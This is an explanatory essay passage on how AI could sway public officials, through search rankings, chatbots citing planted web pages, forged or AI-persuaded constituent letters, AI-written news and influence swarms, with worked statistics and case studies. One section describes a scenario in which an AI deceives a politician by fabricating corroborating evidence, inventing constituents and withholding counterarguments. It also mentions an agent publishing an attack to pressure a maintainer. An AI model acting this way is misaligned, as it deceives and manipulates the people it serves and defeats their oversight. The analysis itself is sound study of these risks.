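A tool can also mislead without stating anything false, by ranking some true pages above others. In 2015 the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 people in two countries, in which they changed the order of search results about election candidates. In *A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2016), they wrote that this shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and by up to 80% in some demographic groups.

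In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) applied the method to topics other than elections. They ran three experiments with 1,137 Americans, excluding people with strong opinions on the topic. They list more than a dozen full or partial replications of the original effect, though Epstein's own group ran some of these.

Noticing the slant may not protect people from it. Epstein and Li describe an earlier experiment with over 2,000 people in which the 8.6% who recognised the bias shifted even further than the rest. But people who spot a bias may differ from others in other ways, such as reading the results more closely, so the comparison doesn't show that a warning would be useless.

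People who have already made up their minds respond differently. *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024) describes an experiment with participants who held strong views on a debated topic. Those who saw biased rankings tended to read more of the material that opposed their views, and 19% of users gave up on the search. Rankings therefore probably matter most on technical questions where nobody has a settled opinion.

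Unlike a search ranking, a chatbot that searches the web reads the pages and writes an answer. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* reports an experiment on ranked-choice voting, a policy that many Americans know little about. Some participants got information that favoured it and others got information against it, in either a neutral or a flattering tone. The slant strongly affected their attitudes, and the flattery had a smaller effect. People who already knew something about the policy were harder to persuade.

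Anybody who can publish web pages can try to influence such answers without any access to the chatbot. If a chatbot relies on the pages it finds, its answer can include planted material without making clear who wrote it or why. This should be easiest on narrow subjects where little else has been published, such as a diagnostic system's record in a few pilot hospitals. The experiment shows that slanted material has an effect once it is in an answer, but not how often planted pages end up in answers.

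The company's press releases could have the same effect without trickery. If they are the only pages about the pilot, every chatbot that searches for it will find them. A limit on contacting officials would not cover either case.

### Which tools governments share

Official registers give some idea of how many offices depend on the same tools. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems at 42 federal organisations, 86% of them for internal use. Microsoft was the largest outside supplier, with 46 systems. Several departments had adopted or adapted CANChat, a chatbot from the country's broadcasting and telecoms regulator.

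Forty-six systems out of 409 is far from a monopoly, and the departments built 43% of the systems themselves. But a government that builds its own chatbot can still depend on an outside company's model. According to AlgorithmWatch, Britain's Redbox ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Switzerland's GovGPT runs on one from Meta.

The tools also change quickly. Redbox had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, but by October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free. The Cabinet Office is moving to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice has a deal to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT. At least in Britain, a few commercial tools seem to be replacing small in-house ones, which makes departments more likely to make the same errors.

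Registers leave out a lot. Most of Canada's more than 200 federal departments and agencies don't appear in its register, and about a quarter of the entries don't list what data the system uses. Registers also include little about what individual officials do with AI. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, Claude in particular, to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

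### Could an AI supply its own corroboration?

In all these cases, the common source arose by accident or from somebody's publicity. People who work on AI safety have also discussed a scenario in which an AI creates the false agreement on purpose. The scenario assumes systems that outperform people at any remote job, an AI trying to make officials believe something false, and no precautions against such an attempt.

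In the scenario, a politician's AI warns her that a longtime adviser is secretly working against her. Her chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is rarely in the office. A think tank publishes charts of his past mistakes, which an AI made up. Constituents, some of them invented, write in about the issue he told her to ignore. When she asks her AI for the other side, it gives her only weak arguments. All of this leads back to the same AI, so her evidence is close to the 25% case, though she believes it is the 99% case.

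The AI could persuade her without being especially eloquent, because it has given her good advice for months and she has lost money and popularity when she ignored it. It also sorts and summarises what reaches her, so a correction might never arrive, or might look like one complaint against six pieces of evidence. A rival AI could expose the lie, but only if it had a reason to and a way of reaching her. The argument is only that such an AI could convince her of something slightly beyond what she would normally believe.

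A sceptic can answer that politicians have always had slanted advisers. Experts exaggerate the dangers in their own field, and many have political biases. Officials trust some of them too much and others too little, which leads to bad decisions but hasn't destroyed democracies. On this view, AI advice would do similar harm unless the world became so complicated that officials couldn't understand the issues even after hearing from advisers who disagreed.

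Human advisers had two limits that AI may not have. No single adviser could easily influence many decision-makers at once, and officials still did most of the important thinking, such as considering whether the adviser was right, what he stood to gain, and what his opponents said. An AI that works in every office and summarises the opponents' letters would weaken both limits.

The point about reach is convincing, since the registers already show departments using the same tools. There is less evidence that officials will stop thinking for themselves, and some offices check AI output quite strictly. Today's chatbots would also be bad at steering officials towards the same vote if they often behave as they did in AlgorithmWatch's first test, because a tool that gives Esken's office one answer and Merz's office the opposite isn't moving both in the same direction. A more capable system, though,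 might find a different argument for each office that led to the same conclusion.

With systems that powerful, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The sceptic can accept that officials would be tempted to defer to the AI on every question of strategy, but would attribute this to its competence rather than its persuasiveness. The distinction matters to the board because a contact limit doesn't help when aides ask the AI first simply because it is usually right.

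## Can messages from constituents carry an AI's influence?

Suppose the licensing board receives three letters supporting the hospital licence. An AI wrote the first, and somebody signed it with the name of Ms Adams, who has never heard of the licence. Mr Brown asked a chatbot to draft the second, read it through and sent it. Ms Clark wrote the third by hand. She had asked the hospital system about her test results, and the conversation turned to the licence and convinced her to support it.

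A clerk who phones all three will discover only the forgery, because Mr Brown and Ms Clark will truthfully say that they sent their letters. An AI detector sorts the letters differently.

| Letter | Does an identity check catch it? | Does an AI detector flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forged in a real person's name | Yes, if the person replies | Only if an AI wrote the text |
| Drafted by AI with the sender's consent | No | Perhaps |
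| Written by someone an AI has persuaded | No | No |

Ms Clark's letter passes both checks, yet it probably carries more of the system's influence than Mr Brown's does. Her opinion came from the system, whereas he may well have favoured the licence before he opened the chatbot, although the experiments on writing assistants suggest that drafting with one could have shifted his opinion a little. But the board would be wrong to disregard her. If the system told her about the four missed diagnoses in the pilot and explained them, she is a better-informed patient. If it left them out, it misled her, and the board could not tell from her letter which had happened.

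Persuading people to write is slower than forging letters, but a small number of letters may be enough. If the system discusses the licence with 50,000 patients, persuades 5% of them, and 2% of those write to the board, the board will get 50 letters. That would stand out if it usually gets five.

Javaid (2026), in *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, reported for NPR that political campaigns were using AI bots taught to sound like a candidate to send voters personalised text messages. Campaigns could also use such bots to ask people to write to a regulator, and every resulting letter would come from a real constituent who meant it.

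### The vote on gas heaters in Southern California

The best-known recent dispute over constituent messages concerns forgery. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have set sales targets for electric heat pumps that rose to 90% of heater sales by 2036. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that manufacturers would also have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The agency estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives.

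Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails against the rules, while an item on its agenda usually draws fewer than ten comments. In February 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Public affairs consultant Matt Klink had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility. He didn't answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

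The article at first suggested AI had generated the emails. After it appeared, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the newspaper that AI did not write the letters in this campaign. He said the company was using its AI writing tool in other campaigns, and AI also helps clients with parts of the product such as web page descriptions. He wouldn't explain how the company had found the senders or produced the messages, citing confidentiality agreements.

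The agency's staff had noticed that one email thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. They had also noticed that several messages that appeared to be from different people came from a single CiviClick address. A platform that sends mail for people who have agreed to it might also use one address, so the shared address is weaker evidence than it looks. The email to Nastri shows carelessness, but real campaigns can be careless too.

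Staff then contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails and asked whether they had sent them. Of the five who replied, two said yes and three said they knew nothing about the emails. Clevinger suggested that the three might have forgotten, since nearly a year had passed. The agency said it had too few replies to draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

### What five replies can show

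The agency was right. Even if the five had been a random sample of all the senders, three denials would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 95% for the share who would deny writing. That would mean between about 3,000 and 19,000 doubtful emails.

To estimate the share within five percentage points, the agency would need about 385 random replies. The standard formula for the number of replies is

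*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

where *p* is the true share, *m* is the margin of error and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. The largest sample is needed when *p* is 0.5, which gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or just over 384. Since only 2.9% of the people the agency contacted replied, it would have to write to about 13,000 people to hear from 385.

Those 385 still wouldn't be a random sample if people who never wrote were more or less likely to reply than people who did. If only 2% of the emails were forged, a random 172 would include three or four forgeries. The agency would have received much the same replies if the people named on those forgeries were annoyed enough to answer and nearly everyone else ignored the question. Almost all the emails could also have been forged, because people asked about a comment they never sent may take the query for spam and not reply. If all 172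 had answered, anywhere from 3 (2%) to 170 (99%) could have denied writing.

A better check would be to pick 50 people at random and pursue them by phone and post until nearly all had answered. The margin of error would be at most about 14 points, small enough to distinguish a campaign with a few bad entries from a largely fabricated one. CiviClick could also settle much of the question by showing its records of who agreed to what. Clevinger has said the company contacted more than half a million people. If each sender sent one message, about 4% of those people took part, and there should be a record of each person's participation.

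Some critics have treated the sample as proof. Mary Nichols, who chaired California's state air regulator for 17 years, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that a majority of respondents had denied sending the comments, and described a "flood of fake comments". That majority was only three people, but her call for a full investigation is reasonable, since even three forged letters would be too many.

### Similar cases elsewhere

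The San Francisco Bay Area's air district was considering when to enforce a rule that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reported that a software company had sent the district at least 85 letters on behalf of the Bay Area Council, a business group. In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended a one-year delay. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the quarter when the council ran the campaign, but the council didn't say what the money was for.

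Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they hadn't written the letters sent in their names. The group behind the campaign denied using AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the 85 letters were the whole campaign and all ten people remembered correctly, at least 12% of the letters were forged. This is stronger evidence of forgery than the South Coast sample, even though this campaign was far smaller.

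In Ohio, advocates for clean energy and good government complain of comments submitted in the names of people who never authorised them or don't exist. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, said that regulators had done little about the problem. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails about a gas pipeline that seemed to come from constituents, and learned that the supposed senders had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. CiviClick had also worked on that campaign.

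The groups behind these campaigns were free to approach officials directly, and in Southern California they did, so none of the campaigns is an example of channel substitution. But the cases show how easy it can be to present someone else's words as a constituent's. That would matter more if a contact limit had barred the groups from approaching officials themselves.

### Do such messages change votes?

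Klink said in a trade magazine that the South Coast emails "made a massive difference in turning the tide", but the article was sponsored and he was praising a service. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Yet by Klink's own count, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. Janet Nguyen, one of the members who voted no, objected to the higher cost of appliances, and she could have objected to that without reading the emails.

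The rules would have needed yes votes from two of the seven opponents to pass, since one switch would have produced a 6–6 tie. It is impossible to tell from the result of one vote whether the emails swayed two people. Researchers have therefore run field experiments, in which they randomly choose which legislators receive messages and compare them with the rest.

In *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators' offices answer AI-written emails. They sent more than 30,000 emails on six policy issues, some written by students and the others by GPT-3, to about 7,000 American state legislators. The reply rate was about two percentage points lower for the AI-written emails. Most offices evidently couldn't tell the difference or didn't mind, and current models write much better than GPT-3 did. But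 a reply takes an office only a few minutes and commits the legislator to very little, so the experiment doesn't show that the emails changed anybody's position.

Daniel Bergan's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) tested whether emails affect legislators' votes. Supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill emailed randomly selected New Hampshire legislators. The emails raised support for the bill by roughly 20 percentage points, a very large effect for a few messages.

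For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a tax rebate that the state legislature was about to vote on. They sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

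By contrast, a later paper by Matthew Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer, *The Limits of Lobbying*, found no detectable effect of lobbying on legislators' behaviour in four field experiments in two state legislatures.

Chance could explain a good deal of this disagreement. Legislatures are small, so these experiments are too. If researchers split 140 legislators into two equal groups and about half of each group votes for a bill, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 17 points. Smaller differences can't be distinguished from chance, so the experiment could easily miss a true effect of 10 points, and an effect it does detect will often look larger than it is. Four such experiments combined would have a margin of about 8 points, which would make a null result more informative but still wouldn't rule out an effect large enough to decide a close vote.

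The legislators also learned different things. A legislator probably learns something new from a district poll, and the earlier evidence on senior congressional aides suggests that her staff may not know it either. An email from an advocacy group's supporter mostly shows her that the group has supporters. Neither would matter much if she had already made up her mind about the bill. On this reading, constituent messages matter when they change an official's estimate of what the public wants.

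If that is right, forgery is dangerous because it gives an official false information about the public. The danger is probably greater at a little-known agency than in a legislature, because 20,000 emails would stand out to a board that normally gets a handful, while a legislator who already gets hundreds a week may hardly notice more.

The experiments don't settle whether emails decided the South Coast vote. If the emails changed each of the 12 voting members' chance of voting a given way by 20 percentage points, they would have changed 2.4 votes on average, enough to reverse the result. With an effect of 2 points, they would have changed about a quarter of a vote. Neither figure applies very well to South Coast, because the 20-point effect was measured with a few emails to each legislator and the South Coast members received thousands.

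Better writing may not make a message much more influential. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied a petition website that gave its users an AI writing tool. Raters scored 417 petitions for persuasiveness without being asked to sign them. The average score rose from 2.46 before the tool arrived to 3.12 afterwards, but the petitions' outcomes didn't change. The people who respond to online petitions aren't officials, but an official who wants to know how many constituents care about a bill also has little reason to favor well-written messages.

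### What California's new law covers

State senator Christopher Cabaldon cited the South Coast case when he introduced SB 1159, the law on AI and public participation that California's governor signed in September. The legislature passed it without a single vote against it in the final tallies, 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate. Like most California laws signed in autumn, it should take effect on January 1. The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, has 13 sections:

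- Section 1 gives the reasons. It warns that AI could submit thousands or millions of comments and records requests and drown out human participation. It also states that the act implies nothing about who counts as a person under other laws.
- Sections 2 and 4 to 12 write the exclusion of AI systems from the term "person" into the seven laws, which cover public records, open meetings, rulemaking and hearings, environmental review, and coastal planning. The exclusion also applies to autonomous agents and robots.
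- The same sections let agencies use a "disclosure verification tool" to find out whether AI is present.
- They also protect people who use AI for their own dealings with an agency, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".
- Section 3 contains the only prohibition. Nobody may knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a natural person appeared before an agency, submitted information to it or otherwise engaged with it. The section doesn't set a penalty.
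- Section 13 explains why the changes to public access are consistent with the state constitution.

In practice, an agency no longer has the same duties to an AI system as to a person. Cabaldon's examples were the ten-day deadline for responding to a records request and the three minutes a speaker gets at a school board meeting.

Section 3's prohibition applies to Ms Adams's letter because somebody used AI to pretend that she had written to the board. It would not apply if the forger had typed the letter himself. If Clevinger is right that AI didn't write the emails in the South Coast case, which inspired the law, section 3 may not have covered them even if every one was forged. Prosecutors could try to argue that AI elsewhere in CiviClick's product was part of the deception, or rely on older laws against fraud and identity theft. CiviClick supports SB 1159 and says its platform already complies.

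Mr Brown's letter is clearly allowed. A campaign that persuades 20,000 people to send one AI-drafted letter each would probably be allowed too, since sending one letter is ordinary participation for each person. Ms Clark wrote her letter without AI, so the law doesn't apply to it.

The verification tool is of limited use against written messages. SB 1159 refers to the tools that another state law, the AI Transparency Act, requires large AI providers to offer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes these as tools for detecting whether a provider's own system generated or altered audio, images or video. They might expose an AI-generated witness who testifies by video, but the South Coast board received text.

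The version of the bill that reached the committee in June 2026 had the new definition of a person, but it lacked the ban on false representation and the protection for people who use AI themselves. The committee proposed adding both. The protection matters to people with disabilities, who may depend on the same software that a forger uses.

Agencies can check identities without waiting for a detector. The South Coast district is considering a secure portal for comments, and the Bay Area district may replace its email system with a website. A portal that confirms each sender's identity would stop most low-effort forgeries, but it would not stop Ms Clark's letter. It would also put off some real people, particularly those who struggle with online forms or fear giving their details to a government.

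### When staff can't keep up with the mail

Even if constituents' messages don't change an official's mind, they take up her staff's time. British MPs' offices and other public bodies have begun to complain about this. According to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report from November, an experienced caseworker for a Labour MP estimated that half of the emails her office receives are "some form of AI". A trade union official said that casework had at least doubled in offices that keep their own figures, but those may be the offices with the biggest problem.

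*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) distinguishes between increases in the number of requests and in the complexity of each one. The British evidence so far points at least as much to complexity. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, only 5% more than its previous record. The head of an association of council lawyers said that a typical complaint had grown from about two pages to around 20, and that the longest she knew of was 200. These complaints also cite laws from the wrong country, and sometimes laws that don't exist.

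Limits on how often someone can write do little to stop long, complex complaints, since a 200-page complaint is a single message. The volume test in SB 1159 has the same weakness. Some British ombudsmen are introducing length limits for complaints, or online forms that restrict attachments, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. A length limit at least applies equally to everyone, and an honest complainant can usually explain what happened in two pages.

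Ignoring mail that looks AI-written would be a much worse remedy. If half of an office's constituents use a chatbot to write, the office would stop hearing from half the people it serves, and probably from a larger share of those who find writing hard. It would also ignore some people who wrote without help. On the petition website, an AI detector flagged 53.3% of the petitions written after the writing tool arrived, but also 9.4% of those written before. Some of the earlier petitioners may have used an outside chatbot, while others may write in a way the detector mistakes for AI. Britain's information regulator tells public bodies that a request drafted by AI is still a request, although they can refuse some repeated or organised ones.

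The office of the Labour MP Graeme Downie has chosen a narrower rule. Vonnie Sandlan, who runs it, said her exhausted staff had stopped replying to campaigns in which people click a button to email their MP. This frees time for constituents with individual problems, such as a benefit claim, who would lose more by going unanswered than somebody who clicked a button. But the rule works only while campaign emails look alike. CiviClick offers its clients AI that personalises messages, so a well-funded campaign could make its emails resemble individual letters and get replies, while a small charity's standard text would go unanswered. Constituents who sincerely agree with a standard text would also lose their reply.

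Councils are also considering AI tools that summarise long letters and draft replies. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* notes that some already use AI to summarise information and draft emails, and warns about staff who trust it too readily. Summaries would save a lot of reading, but they could also turn thousands of letters into one document with a single slant. If the licensing board used such a tool, and it put benefits ahead of risks, it could play down every letter from a worried patient while the members believed they had heard from the public.

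mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) suggests making each case useful to more people. The British civic technology charity runs a website that publishes freedom of information requests so that others needn't ask again, and it would like MPs' offices to learn from casework in a similar way. If 40 constituents complain about the same benefits office, finding out what has gone wrong there may help more people than 40 separate replies. It also depends less on who wrote the letters, because staff can check whether the benefits office is paying people late. They can't check as easily whether 40 people sincerely want a hospital licence. For that, a board would learn more from a random poll of 385 people than from 20,000 emails it can't verify.

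## Can an AI influence officials through the press and public debate?

Few boards commission a random-sample poll. Their members judge public opinion from newspapers, social media and the people they meet, and an AI system can influence all of these without contacting any board member.

### How coverage affects a vote

Press coverage helps determine which issues officials have to respond to. Suppose two local papers report that a rural hospital has gone six months without a radiologist. The licensing board's members will have to comment, and the hospital system will start to look like a solution. Both stories may be entirely true. An AI that wanted this result would only have to find a suitable story and get a few outlets to run it, while equally true stories about missed diagnoses got less space.

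Coverage also changes what officials think the public wants. A member who sees dozens of posts and several letters to the editor in favour of the licence may conclude that the state's residents support it. If many of them do, a reporter or an AI can create that impression by quoting supporters and leaving out everyone else. Falsehood is most useful when hardly anybody supports the licence, because someone then has to invent supporters, though the claims attributed to them about the system can still be accurate.

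Even a member who knows what the public thinks may worry about her own reputation. If she expects headlines blaming her for the next patient who waits too long, voting no becomes harder. The prospect of bad publicity is enough, even if the headlines would contain no false claim. The coding agent that published an attack on a matplotlib maintainer made refusal harder in much the same way.

A fact-checker would therefore miss much of the influence that reaches officials through the press.

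### What a few small outlets can do

The effect of news coverage is hard to measure because editors choose stories that already interest their readers, who might have discussed the subject anyway. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, got around this by randomising when real articles appeared. They worked with 48 mostly small outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiment, including *The Nation* and *The Progressive*.

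In each of 35 experiments, the researchers picked one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate. Two to five outlets agreed on a narrower subject within that area and wrote articles about it. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news in the area and tossed a coin to decide which week the articles would run. The other week was the control. They compared the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in the two weeks.

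Posts rose by 19.4% on the first day, but the effect on volume was gone by the sixth. Over the six days, the articles led to 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's volume, or about 10% of the volume for the whole period. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the side the articles took.

This is a lot for about three small outlets, and a large one may have a much bigger effect. King and colleagues looked informally at a *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water and found that posts on water policy rose by more than 300% in a day, though they could not randomise that story.

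The main result is less precise than it looks, since by the researchers' own account a rough confidence interval would run from about zero to twice the estimate. They stopped running experiments once the effect was statistically significant, which saves money but tends to produce overestimates. They also measured what people posted between 2014 and 2016, not what any official did in response.

People may also speak up without having changed their minds. For *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (2025), Anand, King and colleagues ran four experiments with Focus Online, a German news site that reaches about 45% of the country's adult internet users each month. The experiments had about 15,000 participants in total and compared the effects of true and false news about crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. The site's choice of what to publish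 had a large effect on readers' factual knowledge but almost none on their political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term.

The German and American results are compatible if coverage mainly prompts people who already agree with it to say so. A board member who follows social media would see opinion appear to shift towards the licence, even though a poll would show no change.

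### Officials already misjudge the public

Politicians have made such mistakes before. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed 3,765 American politicians about their constituents' opinions on nine issues. In 2012 and 2014, state politicians from both parties dramatically overestimated support for conservative policies, with Republicans accounting for much of the error. Researchers have since found that politicians in other countries misread public opinion too.

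Unelected people are no better at judging public opinion. The Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* describes work by the political scientist Alexander Furnas, who found that government officials, lobbyists and media figures all think the public agrees with them more than it does. The senior congressional aides surveyed by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues made similar mistakes.

If politicians were only guessing what voters think, they would err in both directions about equally often. Errors that lean one way suggest that their information is slanted or that they interpret it in a slanted way. Slanted coverage could plausibly mislead them further, but this pattern doesn't show that coverage caused the errors. A member who assumes that voters share her opinions may pay little attention to newspaper coverage.

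Changing her estimate of public opinion might not change her vote either. Niskanen Center also describes a finding by Adam Thal that politicians overestimate their constituents' financial struggles but don't change their opinions when corrected. Yet the district polls that New Mexico legislators received shortly before a vote did change how they voted. Information about public opinion may therefore matter most when it concerns a decision the official has to make soon, such as the one on the hospital licence.

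### How much of the news is AI-written

In January 2023, an essay in Schneier on Security predicted that ChatGPT could write letters to the editors of local newspapers. By the summer of 2025, chatbots also appear to have been writing a fair number of the articles in such papers. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers through the detector Pangram, which flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-generated. The rate was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones.

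Much of this text has no bearing on officials' decisions. Weather articles, for example, had the highest AI scores of any topic. Opinion articles matter more because they are written to persuade and officials read them. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces, compared with 0.7% of other articles. Guest authors, who included senators, governors and chief executives, used AI far more than regular columnists.

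Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, but false alarms can't explain these figures. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when almost nobody had a chatbot. The bigger problem, as with the government documents, is telling whether AI drafted a piece or only edited it. Most of the flagged opinion pieces mixed human and AI text, so some writers may only have had a chatbot tidy their style.

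Editors are supposed to catch bad arguments and false claims, but they miss some. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and found at least one invented claim in 41 of them, compared with 5 of 100 articles labelled human-written. Only 7 of 200 flagged articles disclosed to readers that the author had used AI. Even careful editors can unknowingly publish AI text. The *Calexico Chronicle*, for example, ran an article that a person seems to have written but that included a quotation that probably came from a chatbot.

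The rate may be lower elsewhere. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) estimated that AI had rewritten or revised about 2.5% of the news in a sample from three Turkish outlets. It used a different detector, though, and that may explain part of the gap.

### Will sheer volume win?

Some researchers expect AI to dominate public debate by producing far more content than people can. In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) argues that AI will change minds through large numbers of plausible claims, and that one laptop could run a whole campaign. He cites experiments in which short conversations with an AI shifted voters' preferences in the United States, Canada and Poland.

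In those experiments, though, people had agreed to talk to the AI, so they read what it wrote. People can ignore posts about a hospital licence, however many there are. If a voter has time for five articles on the subject, publishing 500 more won't make her read a sixth, though it may affect which five she finds.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages and estimated that 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share has been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since the start of 2025. It was 11.6% on the most central sites and 27.5% on the least central, which have the fewest important links to them and include the sites of a dog-walking service and a hair salon. If someone read nine pages in ten on the most central sites and the rest on the least central, choosing pages at random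 within each group, about 13% of those pages would contain AI text, little more than half the share for the web as a whole.

Organised campaigns have also had trouble reaching a wide audience. In 2016 the Russian Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) reports that 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

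AI has not yet had much effect on public debate, judging by the influence operations that developers have caught. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants and used ChatGPT to help automate their posting. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* reports that the effort to stir up anger about American data centres achieved almost nothing. OpenAI put it in Category One of the six-level Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation has spread. The Decoder reported that an earlier set of operations got no higher than Category Two.

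How many people see an AI-written post seems to depend mostly on who posts it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case in which some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thought the popularity of the accounts was a major reason.

In these reports, OpenAI can only describe operations that used its models and that it noticed, and it has some interest in showing that they failed. Olejnik points out that a professional operation may prefer a model it can run on its own computers, where no developer can monitor its use. A refusal also doesn't necessarily stop an operation. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT declined to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister.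 But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that a Chinese influence operator had used more than one AI model, so an operator refused by one model may just use another.

The Breakout Scale is also a poor measure of influence on officials. An operation that reached only the nine board members would score very low on it, even if it changed five votes.

### Ways around the attention limit

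*Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* found that unknown news outlets changed opinions about as much as established ones did when people read them, and that their main handicap was that people avoided them. This avoidance protects the public only as long as a persuader can't reach people through a source they already use. A chatbot that cites obscure web pages removes part of this protection, because its users don't have to choose the pages themselves.

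Advertising can also bypass editorial review. Many large news sites sell space for "sponsored content", articles that the buyer supplies and editors may not see before publication. In the German experiments, such content affected readers' factual knowledge only modestly less than regular news did. Before running the experiments, Anand and colleagues offered to pay a major outlet to run an invented story. The outlet accepted without delay, and the researchers dropped the deal. The disclosure label tells readers that somebody paid for the article, but they may never have heard of the buyer.

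A more capable AI might also build its own audience. Schroeder and colleagues describe a "malicious AI swarm", a group of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and shared goals. The agents vary what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across platforms. They could spend months in a patients' forum before anyone mentioned the licence. By then they might have the popularity that most fake accounts lack, and their agreement would look like agreement among independent people.

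The article presents these harms as conditional and describes trends that could limit them. People may move to smaller groups or rely more on news outlets they know. But relying on familiar names would give politicians, celebrities and big brands more attention and ordinary people less. The hospital company, for example, could probably get a column by its chief executive published more easily than a patient could get one published.

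Current evidence suggests that competition for attention protects national debates better than obscure ones. A flood of posts about a presidential election competes with the work of thousands of journalists. Perhaps two reporters in the state follow the licensing board, so a single misleading article could be most of what its members read about the subject that month. King and colleagues increased discussion of much bigger topics using only about three small outlets. Two or three articles in papers the board's members trust are probably a greater risk than a million posts.

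### Why a briefing works faster

An aide's memo can reach a member the afternoon the aide writes it, and it can list exactly the options that would change her vote. An article has to get past an editor and find readers, who must react strongly enough for a member to notice. It also has to appear at the right time. In the American experiment, page views of the articles fell by about 96% between the first day and the sixth, so a story published a month before the vote might no longer have any effect.

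Press coverage is also hard to tailor to individual members. The persuader can't tell one about the limited licence and another about rural patients, because both can read the same paper. The nurses' union can read it too and may answer the next day. A reporter may also phone the pilot hospitals and learn about the missed diagnoses, so a campaign for the licence could publicise the best argument against it. A memo carries less of this risk because few people see it.

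A persuader who accepts these drawbacks can use the press to reach all nine members at once. No single aide can block that route, and each member will hear about the story from other people.

### Why restricting this route threatens free speech

A public body can tell its own staff how to use chatbots and ask people who write to it to confirm their identity, but it has no such authority over a newspaper. A rule that kept the hospital system out of public debate would keep true as well as false information from readers, because it would have to cover a patient who used the system to draft an opinion piece, a reporter who interviewed the company about it, and a critic who published its answers to expose its mistakes.

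Schroeder and colleagues suggest that platforms look for coordination and fake identities instead of judging the content of posts. Nobody then has to decide what is true, and people can still make any argument under an honest identity. This approach would suit forged letters and invented supporters, since both rely on fake identities.

But real movements also coordinate and post in bursts. Suppose 100,000 real people and 1,000 fake accounts discuss the licence, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 1% of the real people. If the platform removed every flagged account, it would remove 900 fakes and silence 1,000 people who have a right to speak.

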